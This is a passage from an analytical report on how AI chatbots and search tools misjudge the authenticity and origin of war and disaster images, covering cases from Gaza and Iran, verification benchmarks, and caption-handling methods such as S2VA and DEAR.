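|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Grok placed the Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, as the post did | Yes |
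| True claim rejected | Grok placed a photograph from Gaza in Yemen | No, because the caption supported the right answer |
| Genuine picture called AI-generated | ChatGPT called a photograph of sleeping soldiers fake | Only if the caption suggested that the picture was fake |
| Generated picture called genuine | Grok called an AI-generated video of falling missiles real | Possibly, but the model may have been unable to detect the fake anyway |

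Chatbots also make mistakes when there is no post to mislead them. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a test in which Columbia University's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. Every chatbot called at least one of the genuine photographs AI-generated, and one ChatGPT model did so with six.

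Writing in the scene misled Grok in the same test. It identified the location of a photograph of the 2024 Valencia floods as Venice, Italy, because someone in the picture was wearing a "Venice Beach" T-shirt. Grok had detected many of the clues, including a car's number plate, that another chatbot, Perplexity, used to identify Valencia, but it gave the shirt more weight.

### The Gaza photographs

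On 2 August 2025, AFP's Omar al-Qattaa photographed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Her mother said Mariam had weighed 25 kilograms before the war and now weighed nine. According to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), an AFP report published by Arab News, users asked Grok where the picture came from. It answered that the girl was Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, and that the photograph was from October 2018.

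Grok had already made similar mistakes. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that it misidentified a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza City, which Abdel Kareem Hana took for the Associated Press on 26 July, as one of a Yazidi girl fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in 2014. When US senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of Yazan Abu Ful, a malnourished two-year-old in Gaza, a user asked, "What year are these images from?" Grok's answer wrongly placed them in a hospital in Yemen in 2016.

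The claims that came with these pictures were true, so reliance on the caption can't explain the errors. The users' wording is not a good explanation either. Asking where a photograph comes from is neutral, and asking "what year" might hint that a picture is old but doesn't suggest that it comes from Yemen.

Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traces the false claim about Yazan to Grok's own replies rather than to an earlier claim that Grok copied. Once people had repeated those replies across X, later searches could have returned them as apparent confirmation.

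Resemblance to older photographs is a better explanation. Pictures of starving children from different famines can look very similar, and a model might learn from years of captions and articles about the older ones. The new photographs were only days old. Louis de Diesbach, a technology ethicist, told AFP that a picture like this could come from almost any country with a famine.

The way chatbots search could make the problem worse. The Tow Center found that they usually described a picture in words and searched for that description, whereas a reverse image search compares the pictures themselves. One ChatGPT model mistook a kitchen damaged by an earthquake in Morocco for one shelled in Ukraine, since "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" describes both. A search for "emaciated girl in her mother's arms" could return a photo from Yemen in 2018 as easily as one from Gaza in 2025.

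Grok may also have learned to imitate fact-checks. Its reply that Hana's photograph was not from Gaza "despite recent misattributions" reads like a fact-checker's correction of an old photograph with a new caption. Adam Berry, a data scientist whom Atkinson quotes, suggested that Grok may repeat phrases common in fact-checks without doing the checking. Since old pictures with false captions are common in wartime, training on fact-checks could bias a model towards judging pictures to be old and falsely captioned.

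Berry also pointed to an instruction in Grok's system prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. De Diesbach thought Grok's biases matched Elon Musk's ideology. But Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam's photograph in Yemen when AFP asked, even though AFP licenses its articles to Mistral for training. This makes an explanation specific to Grok less likely, unless Le Chat had found Grok's answer online.

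Giving captions less weight would not fix such an error, and could make it worse. As an invented example, suppose that Gaza and Yemen start out equally likely. The caption multiplies the odds of Gaza by 20, and the picture's resemblance to older photographs multiplies the odds of Yemen by 100. The model would then favour Yemen by 5 to 1, but if it ignored the caption, it would favour Yemen by 100 to 1. Ignoring the caption makes the error worse whenever the picture misleads the model and the caption is right.

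Grok eventually corrected its mistake about Mariam, then repeated it to other users the next day. A correction in one conversation doesn't retrain the model, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.

### Minab and other cases from the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Factnameh reports in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* that Grok misidentified genuine video of the aftermath as footage of a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW confirmed that the video was authentic and that footage from Peshawar looked entirely different.

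Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, collected several other errors by Grok from the first weeks of the war.

| What circulated | What it really was | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of fresh graves in Minab | A genuine photograph from Minab | Jakarta, Indonesia, with other explanations in other replies |
| Missiles falling on Israel like rain | AI-generated video | Real footage of Iranian strikes when users asked in English, and a scene linked to Gaza when they asked in Arabic |
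| Strikes destroying parts of Israel | An earlier Israeli strike on Gaza | Recent footage from Tehran |
| A missile "in memory of Epstein Island victims" | An AI-generated image with the message added later | The writing says "Death to Israel" |
| People pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, son of Iran's supreme leader | AI-generated video | Fabricated in some replies, real in others |

Grok rejected true claims in the Minab cases, as it had with the Gaza photographs. The caption on the footage from Gaza gave a false location, and Grok answered with a third one. Only the English answer about the falling missiles and some of the answers about the pledge of allegiance clearly agreed with the posts.

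Factnameh doesn't quote most of the users' questions or report any neutral wording for comparison. At least one question may have been leading. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM quotes a Grok reply from 1 March that began "Yes, it's true" before placing the Minab video in Kabul in 2021, which would fit a question that had already mentioned Kabul. RTÉ notes that X users were spreading claims that the school strike had never happened, and cites a report by the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat that such misinformation seemed to shape Grok's answers. So when Grok rejected a true caption, it could still have been following other text, either from a user or from a search.

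Factnameh says Grok answered differently in English and Arabic because its answers depend on how people ask. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told the site that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the words of the question. This is plausible, but Grok can also give different answers about the same video in the same language. To separate the effect of language from ordinary variation, someone would have to ask each question many times.

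Grok can also explain away good evidence in other genuine clips. It had placed the Tehran street fire in California, and RTÉ found a reply in which it dismissed the Persian road signs as "edited". In another case, Grok said that a video from Tehran showed Italian flags, which have the same three colours as Iran's.

### When the false caption comes from a search

Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes tests in which its reporters gave the system no caption. Google Lens searches for pictures that match an uploaded one and sometimes shows an AI-written summary, called an AI overview, above the results. The reporters searched for stills from misleading videos they had already debunked. For at least ten clips, the overviews missed a fake or made a false claim about what the picture showed.

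Four of the overviews repeated the false claims from social media:

- A crowd on a beach, apparently in Goa, India, became people on Dover Beach in England.
- A plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024 became the Air India plane that crashed in June 2025.
- A burning mosque in Indonesia became one in Barcelona.
- A crowd waving Palestinian flags in December 2023 became mourners at Pope Francis's funeral in 2025.

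Google told Full Fact that the visual search had found posts combining the picture with false information, and that the overview drew on this information. If so, a false caption can affect a verdict even when the person checking removes it first. Text overlaid on some of the stills might also have contributed, but Full Fact doesn't say whether any of them had it.

The other errors didn't follow this pattern. In one case, the overviews identified a still from a video game clip as an air-defence system and another still, taken moments apart from the same clip, as a SpaceX rocket. The overviews also changed when reporters repeated a search. Searching for a picture without its caption therefore removes the influence of the user's wording, but retrieved text and chance can still affect the result.

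### One video, 312 answers

DFRLab's study of Grok during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is the best evidence of how much the chatbot's answers vary. The researchers collected Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June and used GPT-4.1 to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half were about misinformation and verification. That shows how heavily people relied on Grok, but DFRLab did not check all those answers for accuracy.

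The study looked more closely at the replies to the AI-generated airport video, which had over 6.8 million views. The uploader insisted the video was real and invited people to ask Grok, but Grok told him the video was probably fabricated. Users tagged Grok 353 more times and got 312 replies. Before the community note appeared, 31% of the replies said the video showed real damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport.

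The video and its caption were the same throughout, so they can't explain why the answers differed. The cause could have been the users' wording, changes in search results, or randomness in how a chatbot chooses its words.

Some of Grok's replies said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Changing how much weight the model gives to on-screen text would not prevent such errors, because the model has misread the text.

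Grok was much more consistent about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it said it couldn't verify the rumour. This was a written claim, so Grok didn't have to identify a picture.

### Full Fact's trial of 2026

Full Fact worded its questions more carefully in the trial that included the Glasgow video. Starting in February 2026, its reporters put each neutral question to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models shortly before publishing their article on the claim, and again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some of these entries cover several models.

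Of the 33 earlier entries, 15 involve fake or altered pictures and videos that at least one model called real. Eleven involve genuine footage that a model matched to the wrong event. One involves a genuine video that a model called AI-generated, and the other six are about written claims. None clearly shows a model rejecting a true claim about a picture, but this doesn't mean that such errors are rare, because Full Fact was checking mostly false claims and there were few true ones to reject.

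The prompts were worded neutrally, so leading questions are unlikely to have caused the errors. But the prompts contained links to social media posts, so the models may still have read the captions. Some wrong answers did not match the posts. For example, posts claimed that a picture of a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea. Grok accepted this claim, but Gemini 2.5 Pro said the picture showed the Burning Man festival in Nevada.

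Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected a false caption on video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates, but it wrongly labeled the video as AI-generated. A tester who scored only whether the model rejected the post would have counted this as a success.

Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the trial gives no error rate. Google objected that the reporters had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers. It said the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. By then, Full Fact's articles were online, and the trial had shown that models often give the correct answer once a fact-check exists. For example, all the models that had accepted a fake picture from a Ryanair flight later rejected it. But Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant.

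### Fake pictures of real events

Many AI-generated images depict events that really happened. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews* (2025) examines one that circulated after a stabbing attack on a British train in November 2025 and showed an injured man lying in a carriage. When a user asked Grok whether the image was AI-generated, Grok wrongly said no and added that the scene matched eyewitness accounts. Grok would have been right if it had agreed with the suggestion in the question.

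A chatbot that checks only whether an event happened will accept any plausible picture of it. Grok made this mistake in 2026 with an AI-generated image of burning ambulances after a real arson attack on a Jewish charity in London. News reports could confirm the attack but not the picture. In such cases, everything the post claims may be true except the implication that the picture is a real photo.

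Google Lens gave several origins for the train picture. One overview called it a still from a BBC report, though the BBC article it linked to did not contain the picture. Others attributed it to a television drama or a police training exercise.

A chatbot may fail to recognise a fake even when the same company made the image generator. In another case, Gemini called a protest image genuine although Google's Gemini model had created it, according to an AFP report that RNZ (2025) carried. Microsoft's Copilot also called it genuine.

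In September 2026, chatbots disagreed about an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly called it authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. The case shows that Grok was still making this kind of error that autumn and that other chatbots could avoid it, although the photograph did not depict a war or disaster.

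### Why chatbots do better with written propaganda

Chatbots did considerably better in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) covers 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each narrative, then asked six chatbots with internet access all 30 questions. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time.

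Under NPR's fairly strict standard, an answer had to challenge the falsehood at the start, analyse the claim or its source accurately, and reach the right conclusion. When researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR does not give separate results for neutral and leading questions, so the test doesn't show how much the wording affected the answers overall.

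The researchers typed these questions and supplied no pictures. A chatbot can search directly for the names and events in a written claim, and NewsGuard had already debunked all 15 narratives. With a photograph, the chatbot must first identify the event, and a wrong guess can misdirect every later search. There may also be no fact-check yet, since people often ask about a picture within hours of its appearance.

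Chatbots can also get text questions about breaking news wrong. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) cites a test by Wired in which some chatbots denied that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. NPR cites unpublished research by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion, in which AI tools made more errors when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. The difference between text and pictures therefore depends partly on what the chatbot can find.

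A Russian campaign impersonated the French magazine Le Point in a video claiming that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. When asked about the claim in a text question, Meta AI attributed it to Le Point itself and mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer. NPR did not count this as a successful debunk.

### What happened after the wrong verdicts

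People used some of Grok's errors to accuse others of lying. After its answer about Mariam Dawwas, critics accused Aymeric Caron, a French lawmaker who had posted her photograph, of spreading disinformation. They accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation after Grok placed another of al-Qattaa's Gaza photographs in Yemen. Users filled the replies to Sanders's post with Grok's verdict on Yazan, and the claim spread to Facebook.

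These errors also led people to dismiss real victims. DW found many users citing the verdict on Hana's photograph as evidence that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. RTÉ says that some called for the authentic picture to be labelled as misinformation.

The Spanish news agency EFE faced a similar reaction when Grok misidentified its Minab video as old footage from Kabul. *Iranian citizens protest in Tehran against the bombings* (2026), a media column in Ara, reports that the correction did not go viral and that a statement of complaint from the agency's professional committee drew many insults.

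In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted a photograph of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that some users were already calling it AI-generated when others submitted it to ChatGPT, which said it was fake. ChatGPT's answer contributed to false accusations that Newsom had shared a fake image. Hany Farid, a specialist in media forensics, and his team authenticated the photograph.

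People can also dismiss genuine pictures without a chatbot's help. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) report in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that some accounts belonging to Iranian opposition supporters abroad called the Minab graves AI-generated. Alt News, an Indian fact-checker, matched the photograph to the cemetery in Minab after a partisan account used a false "fact-check" to target people who had shared it. Neither Alimardani and Rigot nor Alt News says that the accusers relied on a chatbot. Grok also misjudged an image of the graves, but it isn't necessarily responsible for every denial.

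The wider effects are harder to establish. Farid fears that people will stop believing genuine video of human rights abuses. Researchers also warn of a "liar's dividend", in which a guilty person escapes blame by calling real evidence fake. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this has become routine in war and give several examples of people rejecting authentic evidence. But none of these reports measures how many people changed their minds because of a chatbot, or identifies a perpetrator who escaped punishment because a chatbot called the evidence fake.

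## Whether a verifier should see the caption

Since false captions can mislead a model, an obvious remedy is to hide the caption and give the model only the picture. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A caption is a claim that nobody has verified.
2. Models change their answers to fit such claims.
3. A judgment about authenticity concerns the pixels.

It follows that a model judging authenticity should not see the caption.

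Outside information can also sway forensic examiners. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A confession doesn't change the fingerprint, so examiners lose no relevant information if they never hear of it.

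Radiologists, on the other hand, often do better with background information. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, a systematic review, covers three studies that measured sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that radiologists caught. Sensitivity rose with clinical information in all three, in one case from 38% to 84%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, did not improve in that study but did in the other two.

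### Which words bear on authenticity

The captions on most posts are unverified, which is a reason to check them, and a verifier can't check a caption without reading it.

Models do change their answers to fit text, and a detector can also learn to depend on text that gives the answer away. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, Meta's engineers labelled posts as AI-generated partly by looking for phrases such as "AI art" in their text and comments. They then removed 90% of the text at random while training the detector. Without that step, it caught 50% of the AI-generated posts instead of 85%, apparently because it had learned to rely on such phrases. However, a larger share of the posts it flagged were AI-generated (96% against 89%). This is a good reason to hide text during much of training, but the finished detector's prompt still includes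 the post's text.

The premise about pixels is the weakest. It runs together what a question is about and what evidence can answer it. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, sets out a test for deciding what a forensic examiner should know. Let *H* and *A* be two rival explanations of the evidence *E*. A piece of context *C* is relevant to the examiner's task if

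*p*(*E* | *H*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *H*) or *p*(*E* | *A*, *C*) ≠ *p*(*E* | *A*)

In other words, it has to change how likely the evidence would be under at least one explanation. For a picture, *H* could be that a camera recorded it, *A* that AI generated it, and *E* what the picture shows. The caption "This is real!" fails the test because it gives no information about what a genuine photograph would look like. "Paris this morning" passes because, if the cars in the picture are driving on the left, it is very unlikely to be a genuine photograph of Paris. A model that hadn't seen the caption would see ordinary traffic.

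The test set in *MIC* (2026) pairs each claim about a real event with an authentic picture and an AI-generated one. The AI-generated picture has a single detail that conflicts with the place, culture or period the claim implies.

Thompson also gives the best reason for hiding irrelevant context. An examiner who hears of a confession may accept a weaker resemblance as a match. In Thompson's model of fingerprint examiners, a match is normally about 500 times as likely for prints from the same person as for prints from different people. If the examiner lowers the threshold for a match by about one standard deviation, that ratio falls to 39. A jury that hears about both the confession and the match may then count the confession twice. The court's verdicts may therefore get worse even if the examiner is right more often.

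A reader who believes a caption can mistake a chatbot's answer for a second opinion when the chatbot relied on the same caption.

### What cropping removes

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models miss fakes when they see an image without its surrounding context. The researchers collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models searched news sites, fact-checks and social posts for candidates. People then checked each label against evidence about that image, such as a creator's admission or the original photograph. The researchers didn't use AI-image detectors to select images. Doing so could have favoured fakes that are easy or hard for detectors to identify.

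For 126 of the AI images, the collected file included more than the picture, usually the rest of a post. The models received either this file or a crop of the picture alone, with no separate caption, so any words reached them as pixels. The prompt asked only about authenticity. The table shows how cropping changed the share of fakes caught, in percentage points, averaged over eight general-purpose models and ten visual detectors (classifiers that give a score but no explanation).

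| What the crop removed | Images | General-purpose models | Visual detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark or label disclosing AI generation | 25 | −23.00 | +3.60 |
| Text describing the claim | 44 | −10.80 | +5.23 |
| Both | 12 | −44.79 | +5.83 |
| Neither | 35 | +1.07 | +4.57 |
| Unclear | 10 | −6.25 | +8.00 |
| All images | 126 | −12.80 | +5.00 |

GPT-5.6-sol lost the most, catching 62% of the fakes in the full files and 34% in the crops. MiniMax-M3's rate didn't change.

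The models' explanations suggest why the words helped. GPT called an image of a train fake, citing the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. It then accepted the cropped version, which lacked the watermark, as plausible news footage. Another post had two pictures of cricketers celebrating, with a caption placing the scene at the 2026 final. GPT doubted that those players had appeared together at that match. Without the caption, it accepted the same pictures, citing the lighting and the way the players interacted. Kimi noticed that one post presented a tiger as both shot and uninjured.

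A verifier can sometimes use this kind of knowledge even when the caption is hidden. Kimi also rejected a cropped picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, using the fact that the sign had survived the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Unlike a picture of cricketers hugging, the landmark was enough to identify the event by itself.

The fall of 44.79 points comes from only 12 posts. Eight models judged each post, giving 96 pairs of verdicts. Of these, 44 went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. Verdicts on the same post aren't independent, so the effective sample is much smaller than 96. These posts also lost both cues at once, so they can't show which one mattered. The larger groups each lost only one cue and had smaller falls, but they contain different posts with different pictures. The group that lost neither cue suggests that cropping alone did little harm to the general-purpose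 models.

The benchmark may also overstate how often words reveal that an image is fake. A visible generator mark was one kind of evidence that could qualify an image for inclusion, and a fake is harder to document if its maker removed every trace.

A more serious gap is that none of the genuine photographs had a cropped version. A model that became more suspicious of any picture surrounded by text would catch more fakes in the full posts but also reject more genuine photographs, and this comparison would measure only the first effect. Lee and colleagues' experiment with the word "FAKE" shows that this can happen. The crops therefore show that models catch fewer fakes when the words are hidden, but not that seeing the words improves their verdicts overall.

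The visual detectors' gain from cropping is also a weak argument for hiding words. They gained almost as much where the crop removed neither cue, so misleading text is an unlikely cause. The size of the picture within the file is a more likely one. One detector, PE-518, caught 13 of the 126 fakes in the full files, 16 when the researchers blurred the surroundings without changing the picture's size, and 18 after cropping. Nearly half of the average gain also came from one detector, AIDE.

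### Marks that name the generator

A watermark is easier to study than a caption because a tester can remove it and change almost nothing else. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) did this for NewsGuard in *AI Fools Itself*, using 20 Sora videos that presented false claims. They asked three chatbots "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, with and without the watermark.

| Chatbot | Failed without the watermark (%) | Failed with it (%) |
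|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95 | 30 |
| ChatGPT | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Gemini | 78 | 0 |

These figures count a refusal to answer as a failure. Every video was fake, so this test, like the crops, can't measure false alarms. But it does isolate the effect of the watermark, apart from any traces the removal tool left, and that effect is very large. Grok still misread one watermark, describing the video as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

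People can forge a generator's mark, just as they can write "FAKE" on a genuine photograph. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project, found the mark of Google's Veo generator on a viral clip and noted that an editor could have added it. It confirmed the finding with Google's record for the image, which read "Made with Google AI".

A missing visible watermark proves very little. Full Fact's *Video of Ukrainian flag on Statue of Liberty is fake* found a Sora watermark on the TikTok and Threads copies of a video, but the copies on X were zoomed in enough to crop it out. Since August 2026, Google has let people turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and music they make with Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026). Gemini's output still carries invisible marks, but a model that relies on visible ones will probably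 find fewer of them.

Cropping out the text can also destroy other evidence. *Meta's detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse* (Sarwar, 2026) reports a Reuters analysis in which simple cropping made Meta's detector miss more than half of the pictures from Meta's own image generator. A verifier that hides the text should keep the original file for any tool that needs it.

### The context question needs a claim

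Everything so far concerns checking authenticity. When a verifier is checking context, the argument for hiding the caption also faces a logical problem, because no one can answer "Does this picture show what the post says it shows?" without knowing what the post says. *SAFE-MR* (2026), discussing a flood photograph, says a detector has to determine whether the image supports the specific claim about place and date, and not just whether it is on the right topic.

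A verifier without a caption has to work out a claim from the image. *EviScene* (2026) includes a prompt for a model that sees only an image. The model must identify the main real-world fact presented and judge whether it is correct, without forcing the image into a more specific event than it conveys. This restriction is sensible, but for the Glasgow video the fact would be something like "firefighters are tackling a large fire in a city", which is true but does not cover the only error in the post.

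A defender of hiding captions can reply that a model doesn't need a caption to answer "Where and when was this taken?" The model could answer that question first and compare its answer with the caption afterward. *COVE* (2025) works roughly in this order, predicting the image's true context and then judging the caption against it. This is a good reply, but some part of the system still has to read the caption eventually, and the first step is harder without it. Picking out the right street from every street in the world is much harder than checking whether a picture matches one street. In the Tow Center's test, chatbots asked for a photograph's place, date and photographer rarely got all three right.

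### One post with two possible histories

Suppose someone posts a genuine photograph of a flooded street at night with the caption "Flooding in Porto tonight", and that either the caption is true or the photograph shows Genoa several years ago. Suppose also that the model's training included many pictures of floods in Genoa, so its odds from the picture alone are 4 to 1 in favour of Genoa. If it also sees the caption, it multiplies the odds of Porto by 10, which makes them 10 to 4 in favour of Porto.

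| Policy | If the caption is true | If the caption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the caption | Answers Genoa, so a true report looks false | Answers Genoa, correctly |
| Show the caption and trust it | Answers Porto, correctly | Answers Porto, so a false report looks confirmed |

The model receives the same pixels and words whether the caption is true or false, so no choice of weights can make it right in both cases. Whether it makes fewer mistakes by accepting or rejecting such captions depends on how often they are true, which will differ between a local newspaper's feed and X during a war.

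Hiding the caption from the model carries another risk if the user asks "Is this real?" but means "Is this Porto tonight?" The model answers yes because the photograph is genuine, wherever and whenever it was taken, and that answer seems to confirm the caption even when it is false.

A third policy is to show the model the caption and have it check the caption. The model can look for the street in Porto, for reports of rain there, and for older copies of the photograph. If it finds nothing useful, it should say that it can't confirm where the picture was taken, an answer that neither row of the table allows.

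### A hypothesis to test, or evidence for itself

The third policy treats the caption as a hypothesis. If the photograph shows Porto tonight, other things should also be true, and the checker can look for them. GPT's question about the cricket caption, whether those players could have been at that final, is an example. Only what the checker finds counts as support for the claim.

A finding is not independent evidence for a caption if the checker reached it by assuming the caption was true. A model given a caption that places a photo in Porto might read the words on a blurred shop sign as Portuguese, then cite the sign as proof of the location. Human experts make this kind of mistake too. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. *Biased and Biasing* reports that an official inquiry found circular reasoning had played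 a role, and warns that examiners can work backwards from a suspect's print to what they see in the evidence.

Searching doesn't remove the problem if the results are copies of the caption, so *SAFE-MR* treats a source's independence separately from its relevance.

A caption can still count as testimony when the checker knows who wrote it and has reason to trust them, as with a named photographer's caption on a news agency's own site.

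Changing the caption can show whether a model's observation depends on it. If the model reads the same shop sign as Portuguese under the caption "Porto tonight" and as Italian under "Genoa tonight", its reading supports neither caption.

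## Controlling what the model reads and when

If a caption can change how a model reads a shop sign, one remedy is to have the model read the sign before it sees the caption. Other remedies change the instruction, the picture or the model itself.

### Telling the model to trust the picture

Instructions take almost no effort to add, but their effects range from negligible to very large. When Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the text, 16.8% of its answers followed the text, compared with 14.2% when they told it to focus on the image. The image instruction raised its accuracy on photographs with corrupted text only from 50.8% to 54.8%.

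In Liao and Cao's test of news mastheads, a one-sentence instruction to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore the outlet had a much larger effect. The log-odds that a poorly sourced article under a reputable masthead was credible fell from +1.58 to −6.67, and sourcing mattered more than twice as much as before. The instruction specified both the cue to ignore and the evidence to use, which the model could already read well. "Focus on the image" is much vaguer, which may explain some of the difference.

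Lai and Huang tried several prompts on GPT-5.1, using the 499 odd pictures with detailed false text.

| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Prioritise the image if it conflicts with the text | 7.9 |
| Describe the image, then answer | 24.5 |
| Compare image and text step by step | 48.1 |
| Treat the text as possibly fabricated | 48.5 |
| Ignore the text if any of it conflicts with the image | 57.3 |
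| List the visual evidence and the text's claims separately, say whether they conflict, then answer | 73.5 |

Some of this improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than from resisting false text. Most of the better prompts also tell the model to answer about this particular picture, which removes the ambiguity in questions about what is *usually* the case.

A prompt that helps one model may not help another. A step-by-step comparison prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 66.7% to 46.2% and Qwen3-VL Instruct's from 77.8% to 55.5%.

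### Describing the picture before reading the text

Lai and Huang's main remedy, System-2 Visual Arbitration (S2VA), uses two calls to the same model:

1. The first call contains the picture and the question, but not the accompanying text. The model describes what it sees and gives its confidence as a number from 0 to 1.
2. The second call contains the question, the description, the confidence and the text, but not the picture. The model weighs the description against the text and answers.

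The second prompt instructs the model to trust the description over the text if the two conflict and the description's confidence is above 0.7. The model may rely on the text if that confidence is below 0.4, or if the description indicates that the relevant evidence isn't visible. These thresholds appear only in the prompt, and no software enforces them.

In one case, the picture shows salt as a coffee sweetener and the false text says sugar. GPT-5.1 answered "sugar" when given the picture and text together, but "salt" with S2VA.

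The table gives percentage accuracy on the odd pictures with false text. The "stronger prompt" is a single call that tells the model to answer about this specific image and warns that the text may be wrong. In the fourth column, the first of the two calls also includes the text.

| Model | Picture and text together | Stronger prompt | Two calls, first sees text | S2VA | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
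| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 63.7 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 80.8 | 81.8 | 86.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 80.0 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8 | 76.0 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 48.3 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy rose by 55.8 points without hiding the text from the first call. Hiding it added another 20.5 points, for a total gain of 76.3. Hiding the text also added between 3.5 and 8.2 points for four of the other models, but it lowered Kimi's accuracy by 5.2. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hiding the text, because the version that showed the text also invited the model to use it to identify objects.

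A second call alone is not enough. GPT-5.1 scored only 11.8% with a two-call version whose second prompt told it to use its "best judgment" in a conflict. S2VA's second prompt tells the model to answer about this picture, not about what is typical. That wording probably explains much of the gain, since S2VA also raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 61.5 points when the accompanying text was true and there was no false claim to resist.

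The last column shows how often the first call's description counted as a correct answer by itself. Adding the second call raised this rate by 19.7 to 44.1 points. The second call may have used the evidence well, or it may only have turned a long description into a direct answer.

S2VA lowered Qwen3-VL Instruct's accuracy from 77.8% to 68.0%. In one failure, the model output "no tool visible" for a picture of a screwdriver. The second call can't correct such a description because it doesn't include the picture.

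S2VA's advantage over simpler methods also depended on the source of the text. On the 100 odd pictures for which GPT-4o wrote new text, S2VA raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 85%, but the stronger prompt reached 84% in one call. S2VA lowered accuracy for the other three models tested: Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 89% to 85%, Kimi from 88% to 72%, and Qwen3-VL Instruct from 84% to 68%.

Lai and Huang also combined results for odd and ordinary pictures with true, false and irrelevant text. S2VA raised the scores of four of the five models on this combined set but lowered Qwen3-VL Instruct's from 74.3% to 69.6%. An automatic rule for deciding when to use S2VA averaged 71.3% across the five models, compared with 75.3% when S2VA was used every time. S2VA took about 1.5 times as long as a single call.

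### Hiding what conflicts

S2VA can withhold a pasted caption, but a title drawn on the picture still reaches the first call. DEAR, short for Decoupled Evidence Arbitration and Reading, can hide such a title. Zhu and colleagues developed it alongside their benchmark of misleading video titles. The same model does three jobs, each in a separate step:

1. The checker receives the video and the question, but not the answer options. It reports any conflicting accounts of the fact in question, such as a title and an action that disagree.
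2. If there is a conflict, the selector receives the report, the video, the question and the options. It decides which account is less credible and hides it.
3. The reader receives the resulting video, the question and the options in a fresh conversation. It doesn't receive the report or the reasons for hiding anything.

If the checker finds no conflict, the reader receives the original video. DEAR therefore needs two model calls when the checker reports no conflict and three when it reports one, plus software to find and track the text.

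The selector doesn't favor pictures or words by default. It can black out a piece of text wherever it appears, another part of the frame, or the whole frame for a few seconds. It can also remove the entire soundtrack, but not part of it. The video keeps its original length and timing. The reader's instructions describe hidden evidence as unavailable, not as evidence that something didn't happen.

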